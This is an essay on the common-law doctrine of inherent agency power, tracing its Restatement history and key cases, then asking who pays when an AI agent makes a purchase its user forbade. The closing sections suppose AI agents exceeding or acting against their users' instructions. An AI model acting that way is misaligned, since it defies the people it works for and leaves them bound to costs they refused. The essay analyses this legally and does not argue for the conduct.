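# Inherent agency power and a principal's liability when an AI agent exceeds its instructions

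## How a principal is bound, and what inherent agency power adds

Inherent agency power is a doctrine of American agency law that can make a person liable on a contract someone else made in her service, even though she had forbidden that contract and had said nothing to the other side to suggest that she would honour it. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and law professors, named the doctrine in its Restatement (Second) of Agency of 1958 but left it out of the Restatement (Third) of 2006. A Restatement is a systematic summary of common law, the law that judges build up case by case. Courts often follow it, but it is not law. The same problem arises when an AI agent buys something its user told it not to buy, because somebody has to bear the cost. An AI agent here means software that plans and takes actions, such as purchases, with little step-by-step human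 approval.

Agency law deals with three parties. The agent acts on behalf of the principal and under the principal's control. The third party is an outsider who deals with the agent or whom the agent harms. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives the modern definition, under which the relationship begins when the principal "manifests assent" to the agent's acting for her and under her control, and the agent agrees. A manifestation is any word or conduct by which a person expresses assent or intention. Much in agency law depends on who made the manifestation and to whom.

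In August 1928, the lawyers drafting the first Restatement argued over an example in which a grocery owner appoints a manager and tells him, "You must not buy any sugar." The manager buys sugar anyway, on credit, from a wholesaler who doesn't know about the ban, and the bill goes unpaid. The question is whether the owner owes the money. The example comes from minutes that DeMott, who had been the Reporter, or chief drafter, of the Restatement (Third), found in the archives and discussed in *The Contours and Composition of Agency Doctrine* (2014).

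### The ordinary grounds of liability

An agent has actual authority to take an action when he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done towards him, that the principal wants him to take it. This includes implied authority, which covers acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. A casebook on H2O, a platform for open legal teaching texts, gives the example of a car repair. Someone who asks you to fix the brakes has implicitly authorized you to use a half-inch socket, but not to open a laboratory for new braking technology. Likewise, the grocery manager doesn't need express permission to buy flour. He would also have had implied authority to buy sugar if the owner had said nothing about it. Once she has banned it, he cannot reasonably believe that she wants it, so he has no actual authority to buy it.

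Apparent authority exists when the third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and the belief is traceable to the principal's manifestations. Suppose the owner had written to the wholesaler, "My manager does all our buying," and had then privately told him not to buy sugar. If the wholesaler relied on the letter and sold him sugar, the owner would have to pay for it. The manager's own assurance that he may buy sugar would not be enough by itself, because it does not come from the owner.

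Estoppel covers some cases in which the owner has made no such manifestation. It stops her from denying the manager's authority if she intentionally or carelessly caused the wholesaler's belief, or if she knew of the belief and took no reasonable steps to correct it, and the wholesaler then changed its position to its detriment. An owner who hears that the wholesaler thinks her manager has authority to buy sugar, and lets it send another load, risks being bound on this ground.

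A principal ratifies an act when she affirms it after the agent has done it, although it did not bind her at the time. The law then treats the act as though she had authorised it from the start. If the owner learns of the sugar order and tells the wholesaler that she will stand by it, she becomes a party to the contract.

Respondeat superior is a doctrine of tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligent injury, and not of contract law. It makes an employer liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment. For this purpose, an agent counts as an employee if the principal is entitled to direct how he does the work, whether or not she actually does so. If the manager runs someone over while delivering groceries, the injured person can sue the owner without having relied on anything the owner said.

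Suppose that, in the sugar example, the owner wrote no letter, knew of no mistaken belief and approved nothing afterwards, and the wholesaler had never heard of the business until the manager arrived and said he could buy for it. On a strict reading of the ordinary grounds, the owner owes nothing. Floyd Mechem, the Reporter in 1928, took that view. His adviser Warren Seavey said the owner should pay, and two other advisers agreed with him. According to the minutes, the Institute's director was "not prepared to make any answer". The published Restatement adopted Seavey's position.

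### What section 8A adds

Seavey later became Reporter for the Restatement (Second). Section 8A of that work defines inherent agency power, the extra ground of liability, as a power "derived not from authority, apparent authority or estoppel, but solely from the agency relation". Its stated purpose is to protect "persons harmed by or dealing with a servant or other agent" ("servant" is the older word for employee).

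This definition works mostly by exclusion. A court first asks whether the principal consented to the act, then whether she led the third party to believe she had, then whether estoppel applies. Inherent power covers the cases that remain. *The Proposed Abolition of Inherent Agency Authority by the Restatement (Third)* (Crespi, 2005) describes it as a zone that begins where actual and apparent authority end. The start of that zone is fairly clear, at least on paper, but its outer limit is unclear because "solely from the agency relation" does not indicate how much an agent can do to his principal merely by being her agent. Crespi seems right to call the wording "quite vague".

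Inherent agency power protects both people who deal with the agent and people whom the agent harms without any dealing. The drafters included the second group so that they could bring an employer's liability for torts under the same heading. A comment to the section gives two reasons for the power: fairness to outsiders and the convenience of commerce. The second is supposed to help principals too. If outsiders can count on a manager to have a manager's usual powers, they need not check each order with the owner, and employers "as a class" gain from the easier trade, even if a particular owner, like the one with the sugar bill, loses.

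For contracts, the specific rules are in sections 161, 194 and 195, which the drafters carried over from the first Restatement. Crespi warns that these sections may not cover all of the power that section 8A describes. These three sections are still the only part of the scheme definite enough to apply to a set of facts.

### Section 161, one element at a time

Section 161 applies when the third party knows that the agent has a principal. It makes the principal liable for certain acts of a *general agent*, whom section 3 defines as one authorised to conduct "a series of transactions involving a continuity of service". A grocery manager is a general agent. A *special agent* has authority for a single transaction, or for several without that continuity. A neighbour whom the grocery's owner sends to market once to buy flour, and tells not to buy sugar, is a special agent. Under a comment to section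 161, special agents have some inherent power, but much less than general agents. A wholesaler who sold the neighbour sugar would therefore probably need to point to something the owner herself said or did to hold her liable.

The distinction between the two kinds of agent was never very firm. One of the 1928 advisers thought it mattered only as evidence of the agent's position, and another doubted that it gave "any real line of cleavage". These views have some merit, because outsiders trust the manager on the basis of the job they see him do, and continuity of service is a rough sign of such a job.

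The principal must be *disclosed or partially disclosed*. She is disclosed if the wholesaler knows that the manager is buying for someone and knows who it is. She is partially disclosed if the wholesaler knows that he is buying for someone but not whom, as when a man offers a horse for sale and says he is not free to name its owner.

Most importantly, the act must be one of those that "usually accompany or are incidental to transactions which the agent is authorized to conduct". Here the principal did authorise the agent to buy stock for a grocery, and buying sugar is a normal part of that.

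Section 161 applies to such acts "although they are forbidden by the principal", so the ban is no defence against the wholesaler. In a sense, the case falls under the section only because of the ban, since without it the manager would have had implied authority and no special rule would be needed. The ban still binds the manager, because an agent has a duty to obey lawful instructions. An owner who has paid for the sugar may therefore have a claim against the manager, though that claim may be worth little.

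Finally, the third party must *reasonably believe* that the agent has authority and must have *no notice* that he lacks it. This requirement overlaps with apparent authority, which has caused trouble. For apparent authority, the wholesaler must trace its belief to a manifestation by the owner, while under section 161 it can rely on the manager's position alone. Appointing someone to a position may itself be a manifestation, but the Restatement (Second) was inconsistent on this point. Crespi notes that section 27, a "little-known and rarely cited" provision, points towards calling this apparent authority. Under either label, the grocery owner must pay for the sugar because all the elements are present.

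If the wholesaler had heard about the ban, perhaps from a former clerk, and sold the sugar anyway, it would have had notice. The last element would then fail, and the owner would not have to pay. The wholesaler would bear the loss unless it could recover the money or the sugar from the manager.

The owner would not have to pay if the manager bought a racehorse in the grocery's name, even from a seller who knew nothing of her instructions. Racehorses do not usually go with running a grocery, and no seller could reasonably think that they did, so the seller would have to pursue the manager instead. The owner does have to pay for the sugar, although she expressly banned it and never mentioned racehorses. Under section 161, then, what the principal prohibited is a poor guide to what she will have to pay for.

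### When the seller has never heard of the owner

In the second version of the 1928 example, the owner tells the manager to run the grocery under his own name. He buys the sugar in that name, and the wholesaler gives credit only to him. When he fails to pay, the wholesaler learns about the owner, an *undisclosed principal*.

Neither apparent authority, at least in its usual form, nor section 161 applies here, because the wholesaler thought the manager was acting for himself and so had no belief about his authority to act for someone else. Sections 194 and 195 do not require that belief. Section 194 applies to a general agent whom an undisclosed principal has authorised to conduct transactions, and makes her liable for acts "usual or necessary" in them, even if she forbade them. Section 195 applies where the agent manages her business, and makes her liable for transactions "usual in such businesses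 and on the principal's account", again despite contrary directions. Crespi reads section 195 as covering special agents as well as general ones, though a companion section, 195A, gives special agents much narrower powers.

So the hidden owner pays for the sugar. In 1928 this was the easier of the two cases. Every adviser and the director thought she should be liable, though they disagreed about why, and Mechem gave no answer. One judge in the group said that by setting things up this way, the owner had represented to the world that the manager owned the shop. That is a reasonable description of what she did, but it is an odd basis for apparent authority, because calling a man the owner doesn't tell anyone that he may act for somebody else.

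The variations have slightly different results here. A wholesaler who knows that "the owner" has banned sugar knows that there is an owner, so the owner is no longer undisclosed. The case then falls under section 161 again, and the wholesaler's claim fails because the wholesaler knew of the ban. If the manager buys a racehorse in his own name, the hidden owner is not liable, because the purchase is not usual in the grocery trade. The seller can hold only the manager liable, whom it had believed to be the sole buyer.

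The phrase "on the principal's account" further limits the principal's liability. A comment to section 194, which DeMott reproduces, gives the example of a buying agent for a menagerie whose employer has told him to buy no more horses. He buys two, in separate contracts, one for the menagerie and one for himself. The employer must pay for the first horse but not the second. By the same reasoning, the hidden grocery owner would not have to pay for sugar that the manager ordered for his own kitchen.

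### Thurber, Watteau and Kidd

The drafters did not invent these rules. They took them from decided cases, and the cases support them unevenly.

Section 161 rests on Chief Justice Scholfield's 1878 decision for the Illinois Supreme Court in *Thurber & Co. v. Anderson*. In December 1875, a grocer's son ordered cigars and imported ale in his father's name and used them himself, without his father's knowledge. When the sellers sued, the father denied that his son had any authority to buy. But witnesses had seen the son in the shop selling goods, taking payment, giving orders to travelling salesmen and ordering from other firms in his father's name, and the court presumed that the father knew this. It therefore thought the authority the father had actually given was unimportant, because he had let his son act as a general agent for buying and selling, and the public could assume that the son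 had a general agent's powers. The father also argued that ale and cigars were outside his line of trade. But his own evidence was that he kept a general stock with "tobacco, etc.", another witness spoke of a "grocery and saloon", and nobody testified that the goods were unsuitable. The court reversed the judgment in the father's favour and sent the case back.

*Thurber* supports the "usual kind" element, since the court asked whether the goods suited the business. It is weaker support on disobedience, because the father had not banned cigars but said that his son had no authority at all. Scholfield also reasoned from what the father let the public see, which looks much more like apparent authority than like a power that needs no manifestation.

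*Watteau v. Fenwick*, an English case decided in December 1892 and reported in 1893, is the better example. A man named Humble had transferred his beerhouse in Stockton-on-Tees to a firm of brewers and stayed on as their manager. His name remained on the licence and on the sign over the door. The brewers allowed him to buy only bottled ales and mineral waters, and supplied everything else. Over some years he bought cigars, Bovril (a beef extract) and other goods on credit from the plaintiff, who had never heard of the brewers. The county court judge awarded the plaintiff the price of the cigars and Bovril, £22 12s. 6d., and the brewers appealed.

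The brewers' counsel, Finlay, argued that a principal answers for acts against his secret instructions only because he has held the agent out as his agent, and the brewers had held nobody out. To hold the brewers liable, he said, a seller who had trusted Humble alone should have to prove that Humble had actual authority.

Mr Justice Wills accepted that there had been no holding out and ruled against the brewers anyway. He wrote that a principal is liable for all acts "within the authority usually confided to an agent of that character", whatever private limits the principal has set. If holding out were necessary, he reasoned, the secret limit would defeat the seller's claim in every case of a hidden principal. He also drew on partnership law, under which a dormant partner, one whom the public does not know about, cannot rely on private limits to the active partner's powers. Neither argument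 is conclusive. Finlay was contending that the secret limit *should* defeat the seller's claim, so showing that it would does not refute him. And an active partner is an owner of the business, which Humble no longer was. The judge seems to have been moved mostly by the "very mischievous consequences" of the opposite rule, though he did not say what they were. Still, the principal had to pay even though the agent had disobeyed and nobody had been misled about his authority. Section 194 is based on this case, and section 195 covers the same facts. H2O's *A Note on Inherent Authority* (2025) still uses the case to teach the doctrine, while telling students that the term has fallen out of favour.

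The fullest defence of the idea comes from a dispute over a singer's pay. The Edison company was hiring popular singers for "tone tests", in which the audience compared an artist's live singing with a phonograph playing the same song. Coxe (1917) describes the dispute in *Thomas A. Edison, Inc. v. Kidd*. The singer, Kidd, said that the company's representative, Fuller, had engaged her at $300 a week from 15 October to 1 April, whether or not the company found her bookings. The company said that it had agreed to pay her only for the weeks when dealers booked her, and Fuller's private instructions did include such a limit. The jury believed Kidd and awarded her $6,885.45.

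The trial judge, Learned Hand, refused the company's request to set the verdict aside in *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc* (Hand, 1917). He said it was enough to decide the case that an agent who engages singers for recitals customarily has authority to do so without a condition like this one, which was "unheard of in the circumstances". He also attacked the usual explanation, estoppel, as "only a fiction" when the principal has never communicated with the third party and so has not misled anyone. She can fairly reply that her instructions should be read as a whole, and that she never authorised her agent to pass on half of them. Hand thought that her liability survived from older ideas of status, and that courts had kept it because it was useful. People delegate in order "to avoid constant recourse by third persons to the principal", and that purpose fails if every outsider has to check the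 agent's exact orders.

This is the best reason anyone gave in the early cases for binding a principal who has misled nobody. Hand himself said the case did not require it, and the appeal court did not address it. Coxe affirmed the judgment on the ground that Fuller had authority to make the contract.

Hand thought it might be unfair to hold a principal to a "total departure from the general subject of his confidence", but that she must accept the agent's "minor deviations" in carrying out the task. To tell the two apart, a court has to decide what kind of task the agent was given. That was not obvious in *Kidd*, because nobody had hired singers for tone tests before. Hand treated the tests as musical recitals, which were common, so he could measure Fuller's promise against the custom for recitals. Section 161 needs a similar custom. It makes a principal liable for a disobedient act only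 if that kind of act usually goes with the work she handed over, so she is not liable for an act merely because her agent is able to do it.

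## Why the doctrine was created, dropped and replaced

The lawyers who began work on the first Restatement of Agency in 1923 had to find a place for decisions like *Watteau*, in which a principal was held liable without having consented to the contract or misled anyone. By 1927 they were calling this group of cases "the third bottle". DeMott, who found the phrase in the minutes, guesses that the first two bottles were actual and apparent authority.

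Warren Seavey wanted a third ground of liability, but Floyd Mechem, who had written the standard treatise on agency, did not. They disagreed about other cases besides the sugar example. In October 1928 they discussed New York decisions that held carriers liable when a clerk issued a bill of lading against instructions. A bill of lading is a document that a carrier issues for goods, and it can pass from buyer to buyer. Mechem asked whether apparent authority could explain the decisions. Seavey thought it mostly couldn't, because a later buyer of the bill may not know that the clerk exists and so have no belief about his authority. Seavey recalled in his memoir that Mechem left for Chicago worried that these views "interfered with the principal's rights". Mechem died that December, and Seavey took over as Reporter.

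Besides listing cases, Seavey argued that whoever controls a business and benefits from it should pay for the "to be expected consequences" of engaging in it. He saw the same idea behind an employer's liability for torts. On this view, an owner is liable when her manager buys sugar against her orders for the same reason she is liable when her delivery driver carelessly runs someone over. She employs both for her own gain, and some disobedience, like some carelessness, is to be expected from staff.

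Oliver Wendell Holmes had claimed that agency law rested on common sense plus a fiction, left over from Roman slave law, that principal and agent are one person. Seavey replied in 1920 that the needs of commerce could explain the courts' decisions. DeMott suggests that inherent agency power was in part a response to Holmes, an attempt to give agency law a general principle of its own. That would help explain why Seavey made it broad enough to cover both a grocery order and a road accident.

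The first Restatement, published in 1933, recognised the power without naming it. Seavey's 1956 draft of the second called it "derivative agency power", and members of the American Law Institute spent part of their annual meeting looking for a better name. Philip Mechem, a law professor and Floyd's son, suggested "anomalous agency power". The members then approved "inherent agency power" with no votes against. Philip Mechem called the idea "an unnecessary novelty" and predicted that the name would confuse students. Charles Willard, a member of the Institute's council, had a more serious objection to the concept, which Seavey hoped would hold agency law together. Willard said that if this was the true agency power, much of the rest of the subject must really be contract or tort law.

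### Would contracts go the way of torts?

Seavey compared the principal to an employer whose employee commits a tort, in a comment to section 161, the rule for general agents whose principals are known. According to Crespi, Edward Mearns argued in 1962 that the logical next step was "to make contracts follow the path of torts", so that a principal would be liable for any contract within the "scope of the agent's power".

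Steven Fishman attacked this reasoning in a 1987 article that Crespi considers the definitive critique of the doctrine. His main point was that people who make contracts, unlike tort victims, have chosen to deal with the agent. A pedestrian cannot check a driver's instructions before the van hits him, but a wholesaler can telephone the owner or refuse credit. The wholesaler has less reason to do either if the owner will always have to pay. Mearns's limit doesn't help much, because the scope of the agent's power is what the parties are disputing.

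But Fishman also reviewed almost thirty years of decisions and found that the doctrine "does not appear to have increased the burden on the principal". This weakens his argument. He was left with the worry that courts might increase that burden later, based on a few decisions that seemed to move in that direction.

The best known of these is the Supreme Court of Oregon's *Croisant v. Watrud* (1967). A sawmill owner hired an accounting partnership in 1955 to give tax advice and prepare her tax returns. One partner, Watrud, did all the work. When she moved to California two years later, she had him collect her income, pay her bills and keep her books, and he came to write as many as 1,500 cheques a year on her account. He paid some of the money to her husband against her instructions, and wrote at least one unauthorised cheque to himself. After Watrud died, she sued the surviving partners.

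The partners had never authorised Watrud to handle clients' money, and the court had no evidence that accountants commonly did so. That ruled out actual authority, apparent authority and liability under section 161, which covers only acts that usually accompany the authorised work. The court turned instead to the general reasoning in the comments to section 8A, and held that the partnership was liable if the client reasonably believed that Watrud was handling her money as part of the firm's business. Accountants' own view of what was normal was not decisive. The court thought it "immaterial" whether this was called apparent authority or inherent power.

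*Croisant* does remove the limit of custom, so Fishman had reason to notice it. But it falls well short of respondeat superior, which does not require an injured pedestrian to have believed anything. The Supreme Court of Oregon required a reasonable belief and found good grounds for one, because Watrud's new duties grew out of his old ones and the firm was receiving $800 a month for his services. The case also involved a breach of trust by a partner, which makes it a poor guide to an ordinary sale on credit. Crespi, writing in 2005, knew of no decision since Fishman's article that openly applied respondeat superior to contracts. The wording of the comments made it reasonable to fear that courts would do so, but they mostly had not.

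### A power without a reason?

Critics also complained that no one could tell where apparent authority ended and inherent power began. When an owner appointed a manager but said nothing to outsiders, some courts treated the appointment itself as a manifestation of authority and others did not. Crespi considers this a minor problem because the owner is liable under either doctrine, except perhaps when the agent is a special agent.

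The confusion does, however, help explain why Seavey needed the doctrine. Neither of the first two Restatements defined "manifestation". At the 1956 meeting, Seavey resisted a change under which putting an agent in a position could itself create apparent authority. Because he had kept apparent authority narrow, he needed another way to hold the grocery owner liable. DeMott argues persuasively that with a wider definition of "manifestation", apparent authority would have covered many of the cases assigned to inherent agency power.

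She also objects, following the legal scholar Gerard McMeel, that inherent agency power describes the kind of power an agent has without explaining why the principal should be liable. This criticism is fair to the wording of section 8A but less fair to Seavey, who did have a reason. In *A Theory of Agency Law* (2011), Dalley defends a similar one, that a principal who chooses to work through an agent and keeps the benefits must bear the foreseeable consequences. For Dalley, these include unauthorised contracts that a third party is likely to make with an agent in that job.

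DeMott's objection survives in part, because one reason may not justify every kind of liability grouped under inherent agency power. The pedestrian has a claim because he was hurt, while the wholesaler has one because it reasonably expected the owner to pay. A seller that has been warned about the agent's limits has much less reason to expect payment from the owner, and a theory based on control and profit doesn't explain why that warning should matter.

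### The president who needed approval

In *Menard, Inc. v. Dage-MTI, Inc.* (2000), the Indiana Supreme Court ruled for a buyer that had been warned. Menard, a chain of home improvement stores, wanted to buy 30 acres of land from Dage, a small electronics manufacturer. Dage's president, Arthur Sterling, had run the company for years with little oversight, but in 1993 the board began to assert itself. It turned down Menard's offer for part of the land, then told Sterling that he could invite another offer but could not negotiate or accept it. That December he signed a contract to sell all 30 acres for $1.45 million.

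Early in the dealings, Sterling had told Menard that he needed authority from his "partners" to sell. The court accepted that this destroyed any apparent authority, but it still held Dage to the contract, by three votes to one. Sterling was the president, he had bought land for Dage before without asking the board, and he had later told Menard that the board had given him authority to proceed. The majority said that a buyer need not examine a corporate president's powers too closely, and could assume that he had the board's approval unless the buyer had "actual and specific notice to the contrary".

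DeMott criticises the court for binding a principal to a third party that knew of the limit and had heard nothing from the principal to lift it. A company in Dage's position would have to keep reminding people that the old restrictions on its president still applied. Her account leaves out Sterling's later assurance, which matters because Menard knew that Sterling needed approval but had also heard that he had it. It also leaves out that the board waited 104 days after learning of the contract before telling Menard that there was a problem.

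Even with these facts restored, the decision is hard to defend. The assurance came from Sterling, and an agent's word about his own authority is not normally enough to bind the principal. The delay came after Menard had signed, so it cannot explain why Menard believed him. At most it might support estoppel for steps that Menard took during those months. The contract did state that Sterling had authority to sign. But the first contract, which the board rejected, had contained the same statement, as Chief Justice Shepard noted in dissent, and nobody suggested that it bound Dage.

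Section 161 does not really lead to this result, because it protects only a third party with "no notice" of the agent's lack of authority. The Indiana Supreme Court quoted that requirement and then read it very narrowly for company presidents. According to a Reporter's note in the Restatement (Third), the outcome "appears to outrun" the 1958 rules. *Menard* is therefore better evidence of how far a court could stretch the doctrine than of what Seavey intended.

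### What replaced it in 2006

The Restatement (Third) has no equivalent of section 8A. For principals whom the third party knows about, it relies mainly on a broad definition of manifestation instead. Under section 1.03, a person manifests assent or intention "through written or spoken words or other conduct". The accompanying comment, quoted in Wade's *The Double Doctrine Agent* (2007), describes a manifestation as conduct "observable by others, that expresses meaning". Putting someone in a job that customarily carries certain powers is conduct of this kind.

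Section 2.03, on apparent authority, can then replace section 161. The owner has made a man manager of her grocery, and grocery managers buy sugar. A wholesaler who sees him running the shop reasonably believes that he may buy it, and can trace that belief to her decision to appoint him. Fishman had proposed almost the same solution in 1987, but he saw that if the appointment is a manifestation, it is hard to explain why the owner's ban on buying sugar isn't part of the same manifestation. The best answer is probably that outsiders can see the appointment but not the ban.

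This doesn't work for a hidden owner, because the wholesaler has no belief about the manager's authority to act for her. Section 2.06(2), which replaced sections 194 and 195, covers her separately. The court asks what authority the wholesaler would reasonably have believed the manager had if it had known about the owner. She cannot rely on instructions that gave him less authority than that. She must therefore pay for the sugar, but she would not have to pay for a racehorse, because a seller could not reasonably have believed the manager had authority to buy one.

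In the draft that Crespi examined, this rule was headed "Estoppel of Undisclosed Principal". In the final text, the American Law Institute changed the heading to "Liability of Undisclosed Principal" and added section 2.06(1), which covers an undisclosed principal who knows what the agent is doing and that others might act on it but takes no reasonable steps to tell them. The new heading is more accurate because section 2.06(2) applies even if the principal was not careless and misled no one about the manager's authority. Section 2.06(2) looks much like the old inherent power, confined to the cases where courts had most clearly accepted it.

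The Restatement (Third) keeps the ordinary rule of estoppel in section 2.05 and returns torts to respondeat superior, which it treats as a separate principle.

### Which results change

Little changes for the ordinary disobedient manager. The 1928 wholesaler's case is harder, because it had never heard of the grocery until the manager turned up and said he could buy for it. Under section 161 it was enough that he really was the manager, but section 2.03 requires the wholesaler to trace its belief in his authority to something the owner did, and it has seen only a stranger's claim about himself. The owner's appointment of him as manager may well be enough, but the wholesaler now has to prove the connection. DeMott writes only that the new rules can "specify the circumstances" in which the owner would be liable.

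The Restatement (Third) may leave some principals worse off because it drops the formal distinction between general and special agents, and section 2.06(2) applies to both. A hidden principal can no longer escape liability simply by showing that she hired the agent for a single transaction.

*Menard* would probably be decided differently. The buyer's knowledge that Sterling needed approval undermines apparent authority, as the court accepted, and estoppel would require Menard to show that it had changed its position to its detriment because of something Dage was responsible for. Under the old doctrine, a buyer or seller could enforce the bargain without having lost anything by relying on it.

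Matthew Ward argued in 2002, while the Restatement (Third) was still in draft, that the change would let some principals escape liability. According to Crespi, his examples included *Croisant*, *Menard* and *Kahn v. Royal Banks of Missouri*, a 1990 decision in which the court found that the agent's inherent authority was as broad as the agent claimed. Ward was right that apparent authority would not cover these cases even under the wider definition, but Crespi replies that Ward overlooked estoppel. In *Croisant*, for example, the firm was arguably careless in not checking what Watrud was doing for his client. Crespi thinks the principals in *Kahn* and *Menard* might also be liable, at least on "an expansive reading" of section 2.05.

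That reply is awkward for Crespi, because he also fears that courts will use estoppel to bring tort-style liability into contracts. To prevent this, he proposed a comment under which merely placing an agent in a position would not make the principal liable under section 2.05 for deals beyond the position's customary authority, unless the principal learned of the third party's mistake in time and failed to correct it. That comment would make the client's case in *Croisant* much harder to win. Estoppel broad enough to preserve all the old results would have the fault Crespi finds in inherent power, but if it is narrower, Ward is right that some principals will escape liability. The narrower version seems more likely, and it would improve the result in *Menard*.

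Kornelia Dormire, writing in 2001, before any draft had appeared, defended the old doctrine on grounds of clarity. She thought that a principal's own representations and an outsider's assumptions about a job differ "not in degree but in kind", and that stretching the word "manifest" to cover both would make a clear concept unclear. Crespi answers that courts had never separated the two consistently and did not need to, since the principal was liable either way. This is a good answer if the only question is who pays. But later in the same article he complains that the new definition has "no intuitive limits", and cites Dormire in support. Her point has some force when a job is new and has no settled customs, like the hiring of singers for tone tests in *Kidd*, because outsiders can infer very little from the appointment alone.

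### In court since 2006

Dropping a doctrine from a Restatement does not overrule the cases that adopted it. *Croisant* and *Menard* remain precedents in Oregon and Indiana until the law of those states displaces them. The Indiana Supreme Court had become more cautious about the doctrine even before 2006. In *Gallant v. Isaac* (2001), decided fifteen months after *Menard*, an insurer denied that the agency that sold a motorist her policy had authority to bind the insurer. The court of appeals had relied on inherent authority. The supreme court confined *Menard* without overruling it, saying that the doctrine had "no application in this case", and found for the motorist on apparent authority instead.

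Later Indiana decisions show little revival of the doctrine. The state courts' digest, Case Clips (2010), reports an appeal over stolen money in which a title insurer denied that a company selling its policies was also its agent for closing and escrow services. The court began with actual and apparent authority as the "two main classifications", citing *Gallant*. Case Clips (2022) records that the Indiana Supreme Court adopted section 267 of the Restatement (Second) in 2022, under which a medical provider can be liable for someone it has held out as its agent. That rule depends on the provider's manifestations and the patient's reliance, so it does not help a third party who can show neither.

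The Washington Supreme Court's decision in *Chicago Title Insurance Company v. Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner* (2013) comes closer to the old doctrine. Chicago Title had appointed another company, Land Title, to solicit and issue its insurance. Land Title courted estate agents, builders and mortgage lenders with illegal gifts. These included free meals and tickets to a Seattle Seahawks playoff game, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Insurers liable for agent actions* (2013). An appeal court had cleared Chicago Title because the company had no oversight of Land Title's marketing, as Insurance Journal (2013) reports, but the supreme court reversed that decision.

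DeMott cites the case as one where the second and third Restatements lead to the same outcome, because the agent's conduct, though unlawful, was customary in the industry at the time. But it was a regulator's case, and no seller was trying to enforce a forbidden contract. A seller who wanted to rely on inherent power today would find stronger support in *Menard* or *Croisant*, and would be wise to argue apparent authority first.

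## When an AI agent makes an unauthorised purchase or promise

Inherent agency power can make someone pay for an AI agent's purchase only if the law recognises the AI as that person's agent. A comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement (Third) states that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and that programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On this view, a shopping program is more like a telephone than like the grocery manager, so the question of whether it had authority does not arise.

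### Can software be an agent in law?

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) points out that the words "at present" allow for a different rule later, and that the drafters cited only one supporting article and ignored earlier opposing work. He also quotes Matthew Scherer, who argues that agency law already expects agents to use discretion and sometimes to act against their instructions. The sugar-buying manager, for example, acted against instructions.

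Lack of consent is a bigger obstacle to applying agency law to an AI agent than disobedience. Desai and Riedl (2026) observe in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that software cannot agree to act for anyone. The threat of a lawsuit also does not deter it. *AI Agents are not ready* adds that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an AI agent does, so it is hard to identify the principal.

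Chopra and White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), suggested that the law could treat AI programs as "constructive agents". In law, "constructive" means that courts treat a thing as something it strictly is not, because the result is useful. A program could then bind its user to contracts without having consented to act as an agent.

Scholz (2017), in *Algorithmic Contracts*, reached the same idea from a problem in contract law. To make a contract, a party must outwardly show an intention to be bound by particular terms, but even the owners of "black box" algorithms cannot predict what the algorithms will choose. A firm that uses such an algorithm to trade for profit has shown only that it wants profitable deals of some kind. Even someone who signs a standard form without reading it has agreed to a fixed text, which does not yet exist when a firm starts using a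 black box. Scholz concluded that these contracts are probably unenforceable under ordinary doctrine, and proposed borrowing rules from agency law to supply the missing intention. In a post for Oxford Law Blogs (2018), she made the claim for dealings between businesses.

Scholz's approach could accommodate inherent agency power, but her view of assumption of risk counts against this. She accepts that principals are usually responsible for their agents' mistakes because they took that risk by using an agent, but she says assumption of risk belongs to tort law. Fishman made much the same objection to Seavey.

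Anthony Bellia objected in 2001 that giving bots actual authority would create a relationship "unrecognizable as one of principal-agent", because bots follow their programming and exercise no judgement. Kolt replies that such descriptions of the technology are out of date. That seems right, but it doesn't address the point about consent. Shawn Bayern's 2021 objection has held up better. He thinks agency law "needlessly complicates" the response to unexpected acts by algorithms, and American legislatures had already provided a simpler route.

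### Binding the user without agency law

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model statute that 49 state legislatures have adopted. Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An "electronic agent" in UETA is not an agent in the common-law sense. According to the official comments, it is a tool, and the necessary human intention lies in the decision to program and use it. Under a similar rule in the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

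These statutes resolve much of Scholz's worry about missing intention. Hoffman (2026) defends UETA's rule against the philosophical complaint that it rests on a fiction. He considers the fiction useful because it settles "which human is on the hook for an automated transaction".

The law is less clear when the user has forbidden the transaction. E-SIGN assumes that the action is attributable to someone but does not explain when it is. If the program is simply a tool, everything it does is the user's act, including what she told it not to do. UETA's drafters could have addressed this. According to a newsletter from TinyFish, a 1999 working-group memorandum proposed treating a program's operations as the user's acts, but with defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". Section 14 of UETA contains no such defences. Section 10 lets a person undo certain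 errors, but it is meant for someone who mistypes an order on a shop's website, not someone whose own program orders the wrong thing.

Read strictly, then, UETA could bind a user to more than inherent agency power would. Section 161 of the Restatement (Second) covers only acts that usually accompany the authorised work, and that limit doesn't fit an AI agent treated as a tool. The user would have to rely on limits in contract law, mainly the doctrine of mistake, which can release a buyer if the seller knew or should have known that the order was an error.

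### Who relies on the doctrine?

Few authors seem to apply inherent agency power to AI agents by name, and none of the arguments above depends on it. Recent accounts of how a principal becomes bound tend to omit it. *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* (2026), a guide by the law firm Venable, covers actual authority, apparent authority and ratification. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) covers actual authority, "ostensible" authority (another name for apparent authority) and agency of necessity, which arises in narrow circumstances without the principal's consent.

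The omission affects at least one argument. Simon Chesterman, in a 2021 passage that Kolt quotes, writes that a principal is not liable for acts beyond an agent's "actual or apparent authority", and that agency law therefore stops being useful just where AI systems cause the most trouble. But inherent agency power can make a principal liable for acts beyond that limit, and section 2.06(2) of the Restatement (Third) still does so for hidden principals. Chesterman may be right that agency law fits AI poorly, but this reason is weaker than it looks. Kolt takes no side, since he uses agency law to describe the problems and not as law to apply directly.

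Desai and Riedl also use agency law only by analogy. They summarise it as binding a principal only to acts the principal authorised, expressly or by implication, and they also discuss apparent authority. Their reason for protecting third parties is close to Learned Hand's. They argue that nobody could rely on an agent if principals could keep the profitable contracts and disown the bad ones. They want engineers to provide most of this protection. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, would adapt the tools of agency law for AI. Either approach could lead to a rule similar to section 161, even if it didn't use that name.

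### A dozen eggs for $31.43

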